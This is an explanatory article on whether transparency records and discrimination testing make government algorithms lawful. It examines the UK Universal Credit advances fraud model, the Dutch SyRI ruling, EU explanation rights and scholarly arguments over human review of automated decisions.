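# Transparency, discrimination testing and human oversight in the lawful use of government algorithms

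## How a government algorithm reaches a decision and what the law asks of it

A government algorithm is a fixed calculation or a learned model that a public body uses to make or inform decisions about people. Welfare and tax offices use algorithms to calculate debts and to pick out claims that may be wrong. Police forces use them to compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist, and courts and prisons use them to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. The British legal charity Public Law Project had recorded 55 such tools in administrative decision-making as of 2025, according to *Public law litigation in the automated state*.

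Governments now publish descriptions of some of their algorithms and test whether these algorithms treat groups of people differently. Britain and several other countries have not settled whether those two steps are enough to make an algorithm lawful, or whether the law also requires a person with real power over the outcome.

### From a request to a refusal

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for those on low incomes, can ask for a repayable advance to cover bills until their first payment arrives. Auditors suspected that about 100,000 claims were fraudulent in the first 18 months of online applications, according to *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026). The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) responded with several controls, including a model that has scored requests for advances since 2021. DWP's transparency record, *Universal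 Credit Advances Model*, describes how the model works.

When someone asks for an advance, the benefit's computer system sends details of the claim to the model, which DWP trained on past requests and their outcomes. The model returns a score, which is the estimated probability that the request is fraudulent. The system flags every request that scores above a set threshold. DWP's record does not include a figure for this threshold.

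A simpler tool in the same department scans the messages that claimants send about their benefit for signs that someone may come to harm. According to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025), the tool searches for set words and phrases, multiplies them by weights, and marks the message as urgent if the result is over "the chosen threshold". Somebody had to choose that threshold, and a lower one would mark more of the same messages as urgent.

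When a request for an advance is flagged, an official reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. DWP mixes flagged requests with a control group of other requests, and the official is not shown a risk rating or told that a model made the referral. The BBC reported in *Universal Credit* that payment is delayed during the review. DWP says the median delay for flagged requests that officials approve is one day longer than for requests that go through automatically, but the median does not show how long the slowest cases took.

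The claimant may never find out about the flag. DWP's general privacy policy mentions that it may use artificial intelligence to process data, but an official who is unaware of the model's referral cannot tell the claimant about it. The record describes no stage at which the claimant can answer the suspicion before the official decides. After a refusal, the claimant can make a new request or, DWP states, appeal "as standard, with no distinct process for the model". Such an appeal would concern the refusal, not the flag. Over three years officials rejected about 7,000 flagged requests, according to a letter from DWP's top civil servant that Trendall quotes.

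### Kinds of algorithm and kinds of decision

The advances model is a learned model, meaning that a statistical procedure found which combinations of facts went with fraud in past cases supplied by its designers. A fixed calculation instead applies rules that people wrote in advance. In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2025) describes such rules as "if A, then B" logic, such as a program that checks who qualifies for a fuel grant. The Oxford law professor Rebecca Williams points out in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* that even a decision tree on a sheet of paper is an algorithm.

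The difference matters to a lawyer because anyone can read a fixed rule and compare it with the statute. Many learned models have no such rule to read, so the practical test is how they perform over many cases.

A readable rule can still be unlawful. Universal Credit falls when a claimant's earnings rise, and the regulations counted whatever wages arrived within each monthly period. Some people's payday moved when it fell on a weekend or bank holiday, so two months' wages landed in one period and their benefit dropped sharply. The government defended the rule as necessary for calculating millions of awards automatically. In the *Johnson* case of 2020, the Court of Appeal found the result irrational, meaning no reasonable decision-maker could have justified it. Sales takes the case as a sign that courts will not put algorithmic efficiency above claimants' rights. The case also shows the limits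 of publication and human review, since the rule was already public and an official who applied it correctly would have reached the same bad result.

A second distinction is between solely automated decisions, which have no meaningful human involvement, and assisted decisions, which an official makes after seeing an algorithm's score, match or recommendation. DWP says there is "always a human intervention and decision" in the advances system, but it also compares flagged requests with ones that the system approves automatically. So approvals can be solely automated, while a person makes every refusal that follows a flag. Those refusals fit the definition of an assisted decision only loosely, because the official sees a referral without the score behind it.

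How a department describes its process can therefore affect which rules seem to apply. In October 2026 an MP asked DWP how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and what the results were for people with different protected characteristics. DWP gave no figures, but replied in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The word "directly" means the reply does not rule out a model that sends a request to a member of staff, who then suspects fraud. A month later DWP was testing a model to choose which Universal Credit claims to review, and again said that staff would make all the decisions, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Being chosen for review affects a claimant, whoever makes the final decision.

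### What counts as a mistake

A false positive is a person the system wrongly flags. A false negative is a person it should have flagged but did not. The base rate is the share of a population that has the feature the system is meant to detect, such as an overpayment. Precision is the share of flagged people who have that feature.

In an example from Williams, a system has to find the suns among 23 shapes, of which 14 are suns and 9 are lightning bolts. It picks out four suns and three bolts. That makes three false positives and ten false negatives, with a precision of four in seven. Which figure matters most depends on the harm. In a cancer test, the ten false negatives would be the main concern, but in a system that holds up people's money, it may be the three false positives.

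Precision depends heavily on the base rate, and a model can easily beat chance while most of its flags are wrong. DWP reports that its advances model is about three times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. The department estimates that it lost between £0 and £60 million of the £0.8 billion it paid in advances in 2024–25 to fraud and error, which is at most 7.5% by value. If a similar share of requests was fraudulent, tripling that share gives a precision of at most 22.5%, so more than three in four flagged people would have made an honest request. This bound is rough because fraudsters may ask for larger sums than other people.

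The share of incorrect claims has been measured for a different programme, Targeted Case Review, in which DWP staff check existing Universal Credit claims. Automation and data matching help to select the cases, according to Child Poverty Action Group's *DWP's Targeted Case Review*. Staff found 20% of the claims they reviewed in 2024–25 to be incorrect, against an expected 24% (National Audit Office, *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*, 2025). The other four in five claimants were reviewed even though their claims were correct. A case selected as at risk of being incorrect may also involve an underpayment, according to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. The scheme will reach millions of people in the coming years, according to the first empirical study of it, *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026).

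All these measures need somebody to establish the truth. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an equality test of the advances model, treats a flag as correct if an official went on to refuse the payment, so a mistaken refusal counts as a correct flag. The burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses if a fact is not proved, has a similar effect on individual cases. It was central to Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts on the false assumption that people earn evenly through the year.

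### What public law asks of any official decision

Public law governs how the state uses its powers. A British court reviewing an official decision checks whether it was lawful, not whether the court would have decided the same way. As Williams summarises the rules, the public body must have the power to decide, must not give away its discretion, and must follow a fair procedure, weigh all the relevant considerations and no others, and reach a reasonable or proportionate result. It must sometimes give reasons. Statutes add duties on equality, human rights and personal data. Courts also expect some evidence for the facts a decision relies on.

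These requirements apply whether or not the public body uses an algorithm. The table compares them with the two checks, which are a rule requiring a public body to disclose its algorithm and a test for discrimination between groups.

| Requirement | In the case of an advance | What disclosure contributes | What an equality test contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | DWP has the power to refuse, and the right person or system uses it | Shows who or what decides, but cannot supply a missing power | Nothing |
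| Evidence for the facts | Something about this claim supports a finding of fraud | Can expose a poor data source | Error rates for groups, which leave each individual case open |
| Relevant considerations | The decision takes in what matters and leaves out what does not | Shows the inputs, if the body publishes them | May reveal that an input stands in for age or race |
| Fair hearing | The claimant can answer the suspicion | Helps a claimant know what to answer | Nothing |
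| Reasons | The claimant learns why DWP refused, where the law requires it | A general account of the system | Nothing |
| Equal treatment | DWP does not discriminate unlawfully | Lets outsiders question the test | Direct evidence, for the groups it covers |
| Proportionality | The burden on claimants fits the aim | Supplies figures on costs and benefits | Shows whether one group carries more of the burden |

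Lawyers and statisticians use the word "bias" differently. Williams notes that in administrative law it mainly means that the decision-maker has a personal stake in the result. A model that flags one age group too often raises a question of equal treatment instead.

The two checks help considerably with the requirements that concern a system as a whole. After DWP disclosed that the advances model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that the figure "raises questions about the proportionality of that tool". Before the disclosure, nobody outside the department could have supported that argument with numbers.

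They do much less for the requirements that concern one person's case. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, stopped Child Benefit for 23,000 families because its data wrongly showed that they had emigrated. Because it was short of experienced staff, it had dropped a check against payroll records that could have shown a parent still worked in the country. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not 'adequately consider' impact* (2026) took these findings from a National Audit Office report. The auditors thought HMRC was right to look for innovative methods, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC 'must learn lessons' from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026). Even if an equality test had found that the scheme made the same share of errors in every group, each of those families would still have lost money because of incorrect data.

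### What the law requires now

Britain has no statute written for these systems. The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) states that there is "no specific legal framework" for automated decisions by the state, and that it remains unclear whether a public body may lawfully use such a system to carry out a given statutory function. The existing duties come from several places:

- **Disclosure.** Government guidance tells departments to publish transparency records, but Trendall notes that this is not yet a legal requirement. DWP withheld 17 fields of its record on the advances model.
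- **Equality.** The Equality Act 2010 obliges public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The Court of Appeal applied that duty to police face matching in the *Bridges* case of 2020. The Act sets no error rate that a system must meet.
- **A person.** Data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in certain solely automated decisions, under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British successor.

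Judges and law reformers differ on how far the ordinary rules can cover the rest. The Law Commission considers judicial review, the procedure for challenging official decisions in court, "not well-suited" to automated ones. Sales is more hopeful, and expects judges to fill gaps as they did in *Johnson* and *Bridges*. Those cases show that courts can stop a badly designed system, but *Johnson* concerned a fixed calculation and *Bridges* a police trial, so neither decided how much power an official must have over a learned model's flag against a benefit claimant. New Zealand also has no overarching law on automated government decisions, and its justice minister has ordered a review, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026).

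### Three answers

One answer is that disclosure and equality testing are enough. Officials have never been perfectly consistent, and Williams lists hunches, prejudice and the fortunes of a favourite football team among the things that sway human decisions. A tested algorithm treats like cases alike, and its owner can correct a fault for everyone at once. People with an unusual case can still appeal. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, accepted something close to this reasoning when it closed its inquiry into the advances model in August 2026. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) cites the fairness assessment, the transparency record and information that DWP showed the IMA in confidence. However, the IMA examined only whether the model disadvantaged people because of their nationality.

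Others hold that a human reviewer must also have real power over the outcome, because a fair hearing requires someone who can be persuaded. A score measures how closely a claim resembles past claims, and the data may lack a fact that would clear the claimant. The legal test is meaningful human involvement, which requires a reviewer with the authority, information, competence and time to reach a different result. DWP also relies on this argument when it calls the human decision the "ultimate safeguard" in a document written to report an equality test.

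Sceptics of both answers think case-by-case review is too unreliable for the role those answers give it. Reviewers may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and a department short of staff may drop the check altogether, as HMRC did. Nor could a reviewer of individual cases have fixed the rule in *Johnson*. The sceptics therefore favour institutional oversight, in which legislatures, regulators, courts and the public control the whole system before and during its use.

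Whether transparency and discrimination testing are enough can be a question about present law or about reform, and the answers need different support. It is too strong to say that they are enough under British law, because a tested and published system must still have legal authority and give a fair hearing where the law requires one. The law has not settled whether a public body can meet those requirements without a person involved in the individual case. Legislators must decide whether it should be allowed to, and the Law Commission is still considering a general statute, separate reforms for particular departments, or a guide to best practice.

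## The argument that transparency and equality checks are enough

The fullest legal case for doing without a person in each decision is *Regulating by Robot* (2017), by Cary Coglianese and David Lehr of the University of Pennsylvania. It examines whether machine learning would break any of the main rules that bind American agencies, and concludes that agencies could use the technology lawfully if they used it responsibly.

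They argue that the agency must show that its system is accurate, in addition to making disclosures and testing for equality. Once it has shown this, they see no general legal need for an official to decide each case.

### How American law could accommodate an algorithm

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may delegate some of it to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Courts have accepted principles as loose as acting in the public interest. A machine-learning model needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise, so its goal will usually be more precise than the courts require. Courts do object when Congress delegates power to private companies, mainly because companies have their own interests, but an algorithm has none. Officials also choose the algorithm's goal and can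 switch it off. Coglianese and Lehr compare such a model to a thermometer, which officials can use in deciding how to store fish without delegating their power to it.

The comparison is weaker for a fraud-detection model, which estimates a fact about one person from other people's records, whereas a thermometer measures the fish being inspected. Courts elsewhere may also see delegation differently. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian court held that a computer-generated letter was not a "decision", because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching a conclusion. The administrative law scholar Paul Daly, in *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, notes that Britain and Canada have passed statutes to authorise automation in certain areas, including social security. He adds that an agency relying on such a statute must still follow the other rules of administrative law.

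Due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, is harder to satisfy. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the person's interest, the government's costs, and the risk of a mistake, including how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk. An algorithm does not change how much a benefits claimant needs the money, but it can lower the government's costs and, if it is accurate enough, the risk of a mistake. Its developers can estimate its error rate in advance by running it on past cases and counting the wrong answers.

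Coglianese and Lehr looked for the error rates that courts had tolerated in ordinary procedures. Judges accepted rates of 3.3% and 4.4%, and objected to rates of 50% or more. They disagreed about rates in between. One court called 18.96% a "slight" risk, while another opinion treated 11.67% as high. These figures mostly count decisions reversed on appeal, so they leave out people who were wrongly refused and never appealed. Coglianese and Lehr suggest courts would probably accept an algorithm with an error rate below 5%. An agency could also delay each automated decision during a trial period, let people ask for a hearing, and count the reversals.

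That standard would rule out full automation for the British model that scores requests for Universal Credit advances. By the rough estimate in the previous section, more than three in four of the requests it flags are honest, so if a system refused every flagged request, most of its refusals would be wrong.

Coglianese and Lehr concede that few claimants could challenge a model's prediction without expert help, so they propose independent statisticians or an expert review of the model's design before the agency adopts it. They also accept that *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court required an in-person hearing before a state ended someone's welfare payments, might still prevent states from relying on machine learning for these decisions. This is a large exception because welfare is one of the main areas in which governments use these systems.

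The US Constitution forbids federal agencies to discriminate on purpose, but a policy that happens to burden one race more heavily is not unconstitutional for that reason alone. Coglianese and Lehr argue that even using race as an input to a model would seldom count as intentional discrimination. Knowing a person's group can make predictions more accurate for a minority, because a single rule fitted to everyone will mostly reflect the majority. On this reading, the Constitution would rarely require an agency to run an equality test, so the requirement has to come from another source, such as the British duty to have "due regard" to equality.

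In a later article, *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2019) distinguish "fishbowl transparency", which lets the public see what the government is doing, from "reasoned transparency", which requires the government to explain why. American law does not demand total transparency of either kind. They conclude that an agency can meet its duty to give reasons by explaining an algorithm's "purpose, design, and basic functioning", even if its own staff cannot trace a particular result. This would tell a refused claimant how the system works, though not necessarily which fact counted against them. Coglianese and Lehr expect new techniques to make individual results easier to explain.

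Coglianese and Lehr's case is strongest against the view that the Constitution forbids automated decisions altogether. Engstrom and Ho, in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, consider that focus on constitutional law too narrow. They expect ordinary administrative law to influence these systems more, and they find shortcomings in its procedures for reviewing them, both before and after an agency acts. Coglianese and Lehr also relied partly on the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, which the Supreme Court ended in 2024.

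### The comparison with officials

Much of the argument's appeal is that an official deciding in place of an algorithm will also make mistakes. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, cites research finding that the relevant facts explain only about a third of asylum outcomes, and other research documenting implicit racial bias among trial judges. He also doubts that people are easier to understand than machines. An official can explain a decision afterwards, but nobody can look inside the official's mind to check that the explanation is the real one.

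The best-known test of this comparison concerns bail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues, 2018) used records of people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges deciding whom to release before trial to consider the risk that a defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict that risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

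"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated what jailed defendants would have done if released, based on similar defendants whom judges had released. It checked the result by comparing strict and lenient judges, who received similar cases. In its simulation, the model could have reduced crime, which in the main analysis meant failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The model could do this while also reducing racial disparities.

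A later study of New York bail, *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024), supports a more modest claim about judges. It estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, which does not show that a model would beat every judge. Huq thinks the benefits of the bail model are uncertain because police, prosecutors and judges might respond to a better tool by jailing more people.

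The bail study also compared judges and a model at predicting behaviour from a file. A benefits official can gather new information, for example by telephoning the claimant to ask for a missing payslip. The study cannot show how a model compares with a person who does this.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the premise that human judgement is so flawed that machines must improve on it. They argue that automated systems rely too heavily on what can be counted, and that leaving out the rest changes the nature of the decision. Calo and Citron, in *The Automated Administrative State*, add that legislatures give agencies power because of their expertise, so an agency that automates its judgement gives up part of its claim to that power. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, disagrees, arguing that responsible use of machine learning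 might serve expert decision-making better than present practice does. The disagreement is partly about whether expertise means getting more answers right or recognising an unusual case.

### Huq's alternative to a human decision

Huq argues that a right to a human decision would always be satisfied if it required only some human involvement, because people design every model, choose its data and set its goal. To mean anything, the right must guarantee that a person uses their judgement after the machine has classified the individual.

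The case for a right to human review often starts with someone like Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official looked into the result and found the error. Huq accepts that the story is troubling but thinks it misleads people about policy. If everyone who is refused can ask for a review, people with bad claims will ask too, and reviewers will accept some of those claims. Those who appeal may also be the wealthier or better informed, rather than those with the strongest cases.

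This objection can work when few refusals are wrong and fail when most are, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and a reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong refusals but also 10% of the correct ones. The reviewer corrects 40 mistakes and creates 95, so the total rises from 50 to 105. Now suppose 775 of the refusals were wrong, which is roughly what the estimate for the advances model implies if every flag led to a refusal. The same reviewer would correct 620 mistakes and create about 23, so the total would fall to about 178.

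In general, review reduces the number of mistakes when

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *m*

where *e* is the share of refusals that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong refusals that the reviewer corrects, and *m* is the share of correct refusals that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Huq's objection is therefore strong against reviewing an accurate system and weak against reviewing an inaccurate one. His answer to an inaccurate system is to improve it, since a better model helps everyone and an appeal helps one person. But where fraud is rare, even a good model may flag mostly honest people.

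Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court, instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the common performance standards of its industry. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality. He presents the idea as tentative and leaves most of the detail for later work. He excludes decisions that involve moral judgement, and those for which the government has too little data or nothing suitable to predict.

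Statisticians use "calibrated" more narrowly. They call a fraud model calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the requests it scores at 20% turn out to be fraudulent. A model could pass that test even if the department refused every request that scored above a threshold nobody had justified.

### What the case takes for granted

The argument depends on the system having a lawful aim. In *Johnson*, the British case about paydays, the calculation followed the regulations and the result was still irrational. Defenders can fairly reply that an official applying those regulations would have reached the same result, so the remedy was to change the regulations.

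An equality test also depends on what the government counts as a right answer. DWP's test, for example, used officials' refusals as its standard. If officials are as inconsistent and biased as the defenders believe, those refusals are a poor guide to whether a model is right. Huq recognises the general problem and notes that critics of criminal risk scores doubt that anyone has a good measure of a person's propensity to violence.

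The argument also depends on someone having justified the error rates. Neither a court's tolerance of past procedures nor an industry standard can settle how many honest people a government may refuse to stop one fraud. Huq acknowledges that such choices involve values, and that a system usually cannot equalise every measure of false positives between groups. The defenders' best reply is that officials already make the same trade-off without stating it. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty, so they accept some wrongful convictions, and with a model the government can at least show the public the error rate. That reply succeeds only if the government publishes the rate and explains why it is acceptable.

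Finally, somebody must be able to correct a wrong result, and courts sometimes do. In *Barre* (2022), two people lost their refugee status, and a Canadian judge overturned the decision because the decision-maker had not properly answered their concern that officials had used unreliable face matching. But Daly points out that courts will rarely review a decision merely to open a file on someone, and that they usually see only the information the decision-maker had, which may include little about the algorithm. A court may also have no useful remedy. When an algorithm set British students' exam grades, a ruling that the grades were unlawful would not have given anyone a university place.

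Defenders would rely more on audits of the whole system than on individual appeals. The Child Benefit case provides some support for this, because HMRC had dropped a safeguard that a computer could have carried out, a comparison with payroll records. Restoring it would have protected many of the families who wrongly lost the benefit at once. But an improved system does not repay a family that has already lost money, and Huq gives no strong reason why a government could not offer both audits and appeals.

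### The value of being judged by a person

Some writers would object even to a system that met all these conditions, because they think a person is owed more than an accurate result.

One version of this objection is that the state should judge people on their own conduct, not on the records of people who resemble them. Huq answers that even good judgement often relies on generalising, but he makes an exception. If a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time, for example, its owner, who is out, can reasonably guess that it is blue now, while a friend in the room can see that it is. Only the friend's evidence depends on the screen's current colour, so if the screen turns out to be red, the owner was unlucky, but something has gone wrong with the friend's eyesight.

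Huq thinks that evidence like the owner's is acceptable for predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court, but more doubtful for deciding what someone has already done, because punishing people on such evidence does not deter them. He gives this objection limited weight, since most government models make predictions and deterrence is the state's concern. But deciding whether a request for an advance is fraudulent means deciding what the claimant has done. An honest claimant also has a reason to care, because they could have done nothing to prevent a refusal based only on other people's records.

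The argument from dignity goes further. The legal philosopher T.R.S. Allan, whom Huq discusses, holds that people who take part in a decision exercise moral responsibility as equal citizens, and that the law's claim to their allegiance depends on their participation. Solove and Matsumi similarly argue that decisions about people raise emotional and moral considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle and may never handle.

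Huq replies that dignity is a vague idea and that dealing with an official can be humiliating. A welfare claimant may have to describe private failings to a powerful stranger who is rushed or dislikes them. A machine does not judge in that way, and some users of an automated therapy program said this made it easier to talk to. The preference for dealing with people may also fade as machines become familiar.

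This is a good answer to the claim that people feel better when a person decides, but it does not answer Allan's claim about what the state owes its citizens, however they feel. Huq says he is unsure he has a complete response to Allan's claim, but does not find it compelling as a general matter. He observes that governments already make many decisions without hearing from the people affected or giving them reasons, which makes it hard to treat personal participation as a condition of all legitimate power. A defender of Allan could accept this and limit the claim to serious decisions about one individual, such as a finding of fraud.

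Even then, putting an official in the process would not be enough. An official decides each flagged request for an advance, but apparently without first hearing the claimant's answer to the suspicion. If human involvement is valuable because it lets claimants be heard, these claimants do not get that benefit.

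## What disclosure reveals and what it leaves untested

A claimant answering a suspicion, an auditor checking a whole system and a judge reviewing a refusal need different information about the algorithm. A government can disclose that a system exists, how it works in general, why it produced a particular result, or how often it is wrong.

A public register shows that a system exists. Journalists, charities and members of parliament can use it to decide what to ask about, and a lawyer can learn from it that an algorithm may have played a part in the refusal of a client's application. A register entry alone rarely gives grounds for a challenge.

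General documentation describes a system's purpose, data and design, and may include its source code or an assessment of its risks. Lawyers can compare it with the statute, and statisticians can look for inputs that may be proxies for age or race. Most claimants can do little with it, because they cannot tell from a list of inputs which one counted against them.

People can learn from an individual explanation what information the system relied on in their case. Someone who learns that it relied on an old address can send proof of the new one, and a tribunal can check whether the official considered that proof.

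Performance data includes a system's precision and how many false positives and false negatives it produces. Regulators, courts and legislators can use these figures to judge whether the system does enough good to justify its mistakes, and an official can use them to decide how much weight to give a flag. The figures cannot show whether the system is wrong about a particular claimant.

The public has a register entry and partial documentation for the Universal Credit advances model but no precision figure, and claimants get no explanation when the model flags them.

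### SyRI and the secret risk model

In 2020 the Hague District Court ruled against SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a Dutch fraud-detection system whose workings the government would not reveal even to the judges. SyRI linked records from different parts of the state to find people who might be breaking benefit, tax or employment rules. The court's judgment, *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), describes the system.

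A project began when two or more public bodies, such as a city council and the tax authority, asked the social affairs minister to run one. The law let them supply 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, debts, pensions and health insurance. The judges found it hard to think of any personal data that would not qualify.

A processing agency combined the files, replaced names and identity numbers with codes, and compared the records with a risk model. The model added points for each sign of possible fraud, and the agency restored the names of people whose score reached a cut-off. Analysts at a government inspectorate then decided which of these people were worth investigating. The minister issued a "risk report" on each person they chose and could keep it for two years. Nobody had to tell the person about the report, although anyone who asked could find out whether they were in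 the register of reports. Officials could not penalise someone based on a risk report alone, so any penalty would have been an assisted decision.

The government withheld the model, the indicators, the data used in particular projects and the evidence that the model worked. It argued that people would change their behaviour if they knew what it was looking for. It gave a few examples of indicators, such as a person who rents several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registers several vehicles in a short time. It also told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree and did not learn from data. The judges said they could not check this.

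The case turned on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life if the interference has a basis in law and is "necessary in a democratic society", which requires a pressing need and a fair balance between the public benefit and the intrusion. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing need and that the state should use new technology to do it. They did not object to risk profiles as such. They found that the legislation failed to strike a fair balance, for several connected reasons:

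- People could hardly defend themselves against a risk report, or check that the government had used their data properly, without knowing anything about the indicators or the model.
- The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the model might have linked people to fraud because they were poor or had a migrant background. The judges could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with this risk. The analysts' check for false positives was not enough, partly because their method of selection was secret too.
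- No independent body reviewed in advance whether a project needed so much data. Each participating body assessed only its own files.

The court therefore declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect. Its second reason is relevant to whether a tested system also needs human oversight. The Dutch government had analysts in the process, but the judges gave this little weight because they could not assess the analysts' work any better than they could assess the model.

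The ruling does not establish that SyRI would have been lawful if the government had published everything, because there still would have been no independent review. It also does not make publication compulsory, since the judges left room for other legal safeguards that might compensate for secrecy. The judges refused to order the state to hand over the risk models, partly because the claimants could ask for them in a different court, so the claimants won without learning how SyRI worked.

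### What counts as an explanation of one result

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has since decided what a person can demand to know about an automated result. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman, known as CK, whom a mobile phone operator had refused a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked for an explanation, the company said it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The score it showed her suggested her credit was very good.

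The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought this meant the company had to give CK her data, the formula and the value it had assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted the company to provide a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check its account.

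The Court of Justice did not adopt that list. It held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and in plain language, so that CK could understand which of her data it had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The complexity of a system does not excuse its owner from explaining it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result.

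Suppose a system flags anyone with 50 points or more, and gives 30 points for a bank account opened in the past month and 25 for a new address. A claimant with 55 points could learn from such an explanation that she would have avoided the flag if either fact had been different. If the new address is a clerical error, she can prove it and clear her name. If both facts are true, she has nothing to correct, and she cannot learn from the explanation how many honest people have a new account and a new address.

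The Court of Justice linked the right to an explanation to the rights to express a view and contest the decision, because people cannot use those rights properly without knowing the reasons. A company that relies on a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that trade secrets override the right of access. This is a middle course between publishing a model and withholding it from everyone, as the Dutch government did.

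The right is limited to solely automated decisions, so a claimant may not be able to rely on it if an algorithm flagged the case and an official then refused it. The ruling does not bind British courts, because Britain has left the EU. CK's case also shows that a system's owner can give a misleading explanation, and the person who receives it may have no way to detect this.

### How much governments disclose in practice

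Most countries do not require their governments to disclose their algorithms. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries on evidence up to September 2025. Only 18% required public disclosure of government systems, the weakest result for any policy it measured, though 58% had some kind of framework on the transparency of AI in general.

Canada is among the exceptions. Its federal departments must assess the impact of automated systems and publish information about those that affect individuals. Colombia requires public bodies to state a system's purpose, the data it uses and who developed it. The Netherlands, whose government withheld SyRI's model from judges, now has a central public register of algorithms.

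The index measures whether countries have such rules, so the 18% may include some whose disclosures are of little use. Australia has required government bodies to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many of these statements were hard to find or uninformative.

Britain's register grew quickly after the government made it compulsory for central departments. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. The total had reached 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* lists 136 records from 73 public bodies in an undated count.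 Ministerial backing was not enough to produce these records. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who works on the standard in government, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting does not mean teams will immediately submit records.

According to a UK government press release, the policy covers tools that deal directly with citizens or significantly influence decisions about people, with exemptions for matters such as national security. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows departments to withhold details that could harm law enforcement or a company's commercial interests, or help people cheat.

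By the end of 2025, departments had published records for every tool covered by the policy that they had identified by March of that year. This target left out the many public agencies that work at arm's length from departments, as well as any tool that a department had missed or adopted later. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* therefore overstates the result when it describes it as "a full picture" of the use of algorithms in central government services. Nobody has published the total number of tools in use, so the share that the register covers is unknown.

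The number of records is also a poor measure of how much the public has learned. The UK government's register, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, lists a mortgage calculator and many chatbots and drafting aids alongside tools that estimate the risk of reoffending. A complete set of entries for chatbots would not help a prisoner challenge a risk score.

Sometimes a government cannot disclose how a system performs because it does not know. In the United States, public bodies buy most of their AI systems from companies. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines a form that state and local governments use to question these companies. The form has 23 open-ended questions, which companies answer voluntarily. The researchers scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from the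 public sector.

The companies were best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms earning the top score. Twenty-two forms earned the lowest score on training data, often because the company gave only a phrase such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a performance measure without giving a number. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so buyers could not easily compare products.

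Kuehnert and colleagues attribute these gaps largely to incentives. The forms go into a searchable public catalogue, which many vendors treat as a place to advertise. A company that admits a weakness there may lose business to a rival that does not, and may face legal claims. Some buyers did not want the detail either. A finance specialist in one city government cared whether a product solved the problem, not how it worked.

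These findings concern a voluntary form, so they do not show that compulsory disclosure would also fail. A government could refuse to buy a system until the company supplied its error rates. Kuehnert and colleagues also found that the forms could at least start a conversation. For example, one company wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review, and a buyer could then ask what the reviewers do.

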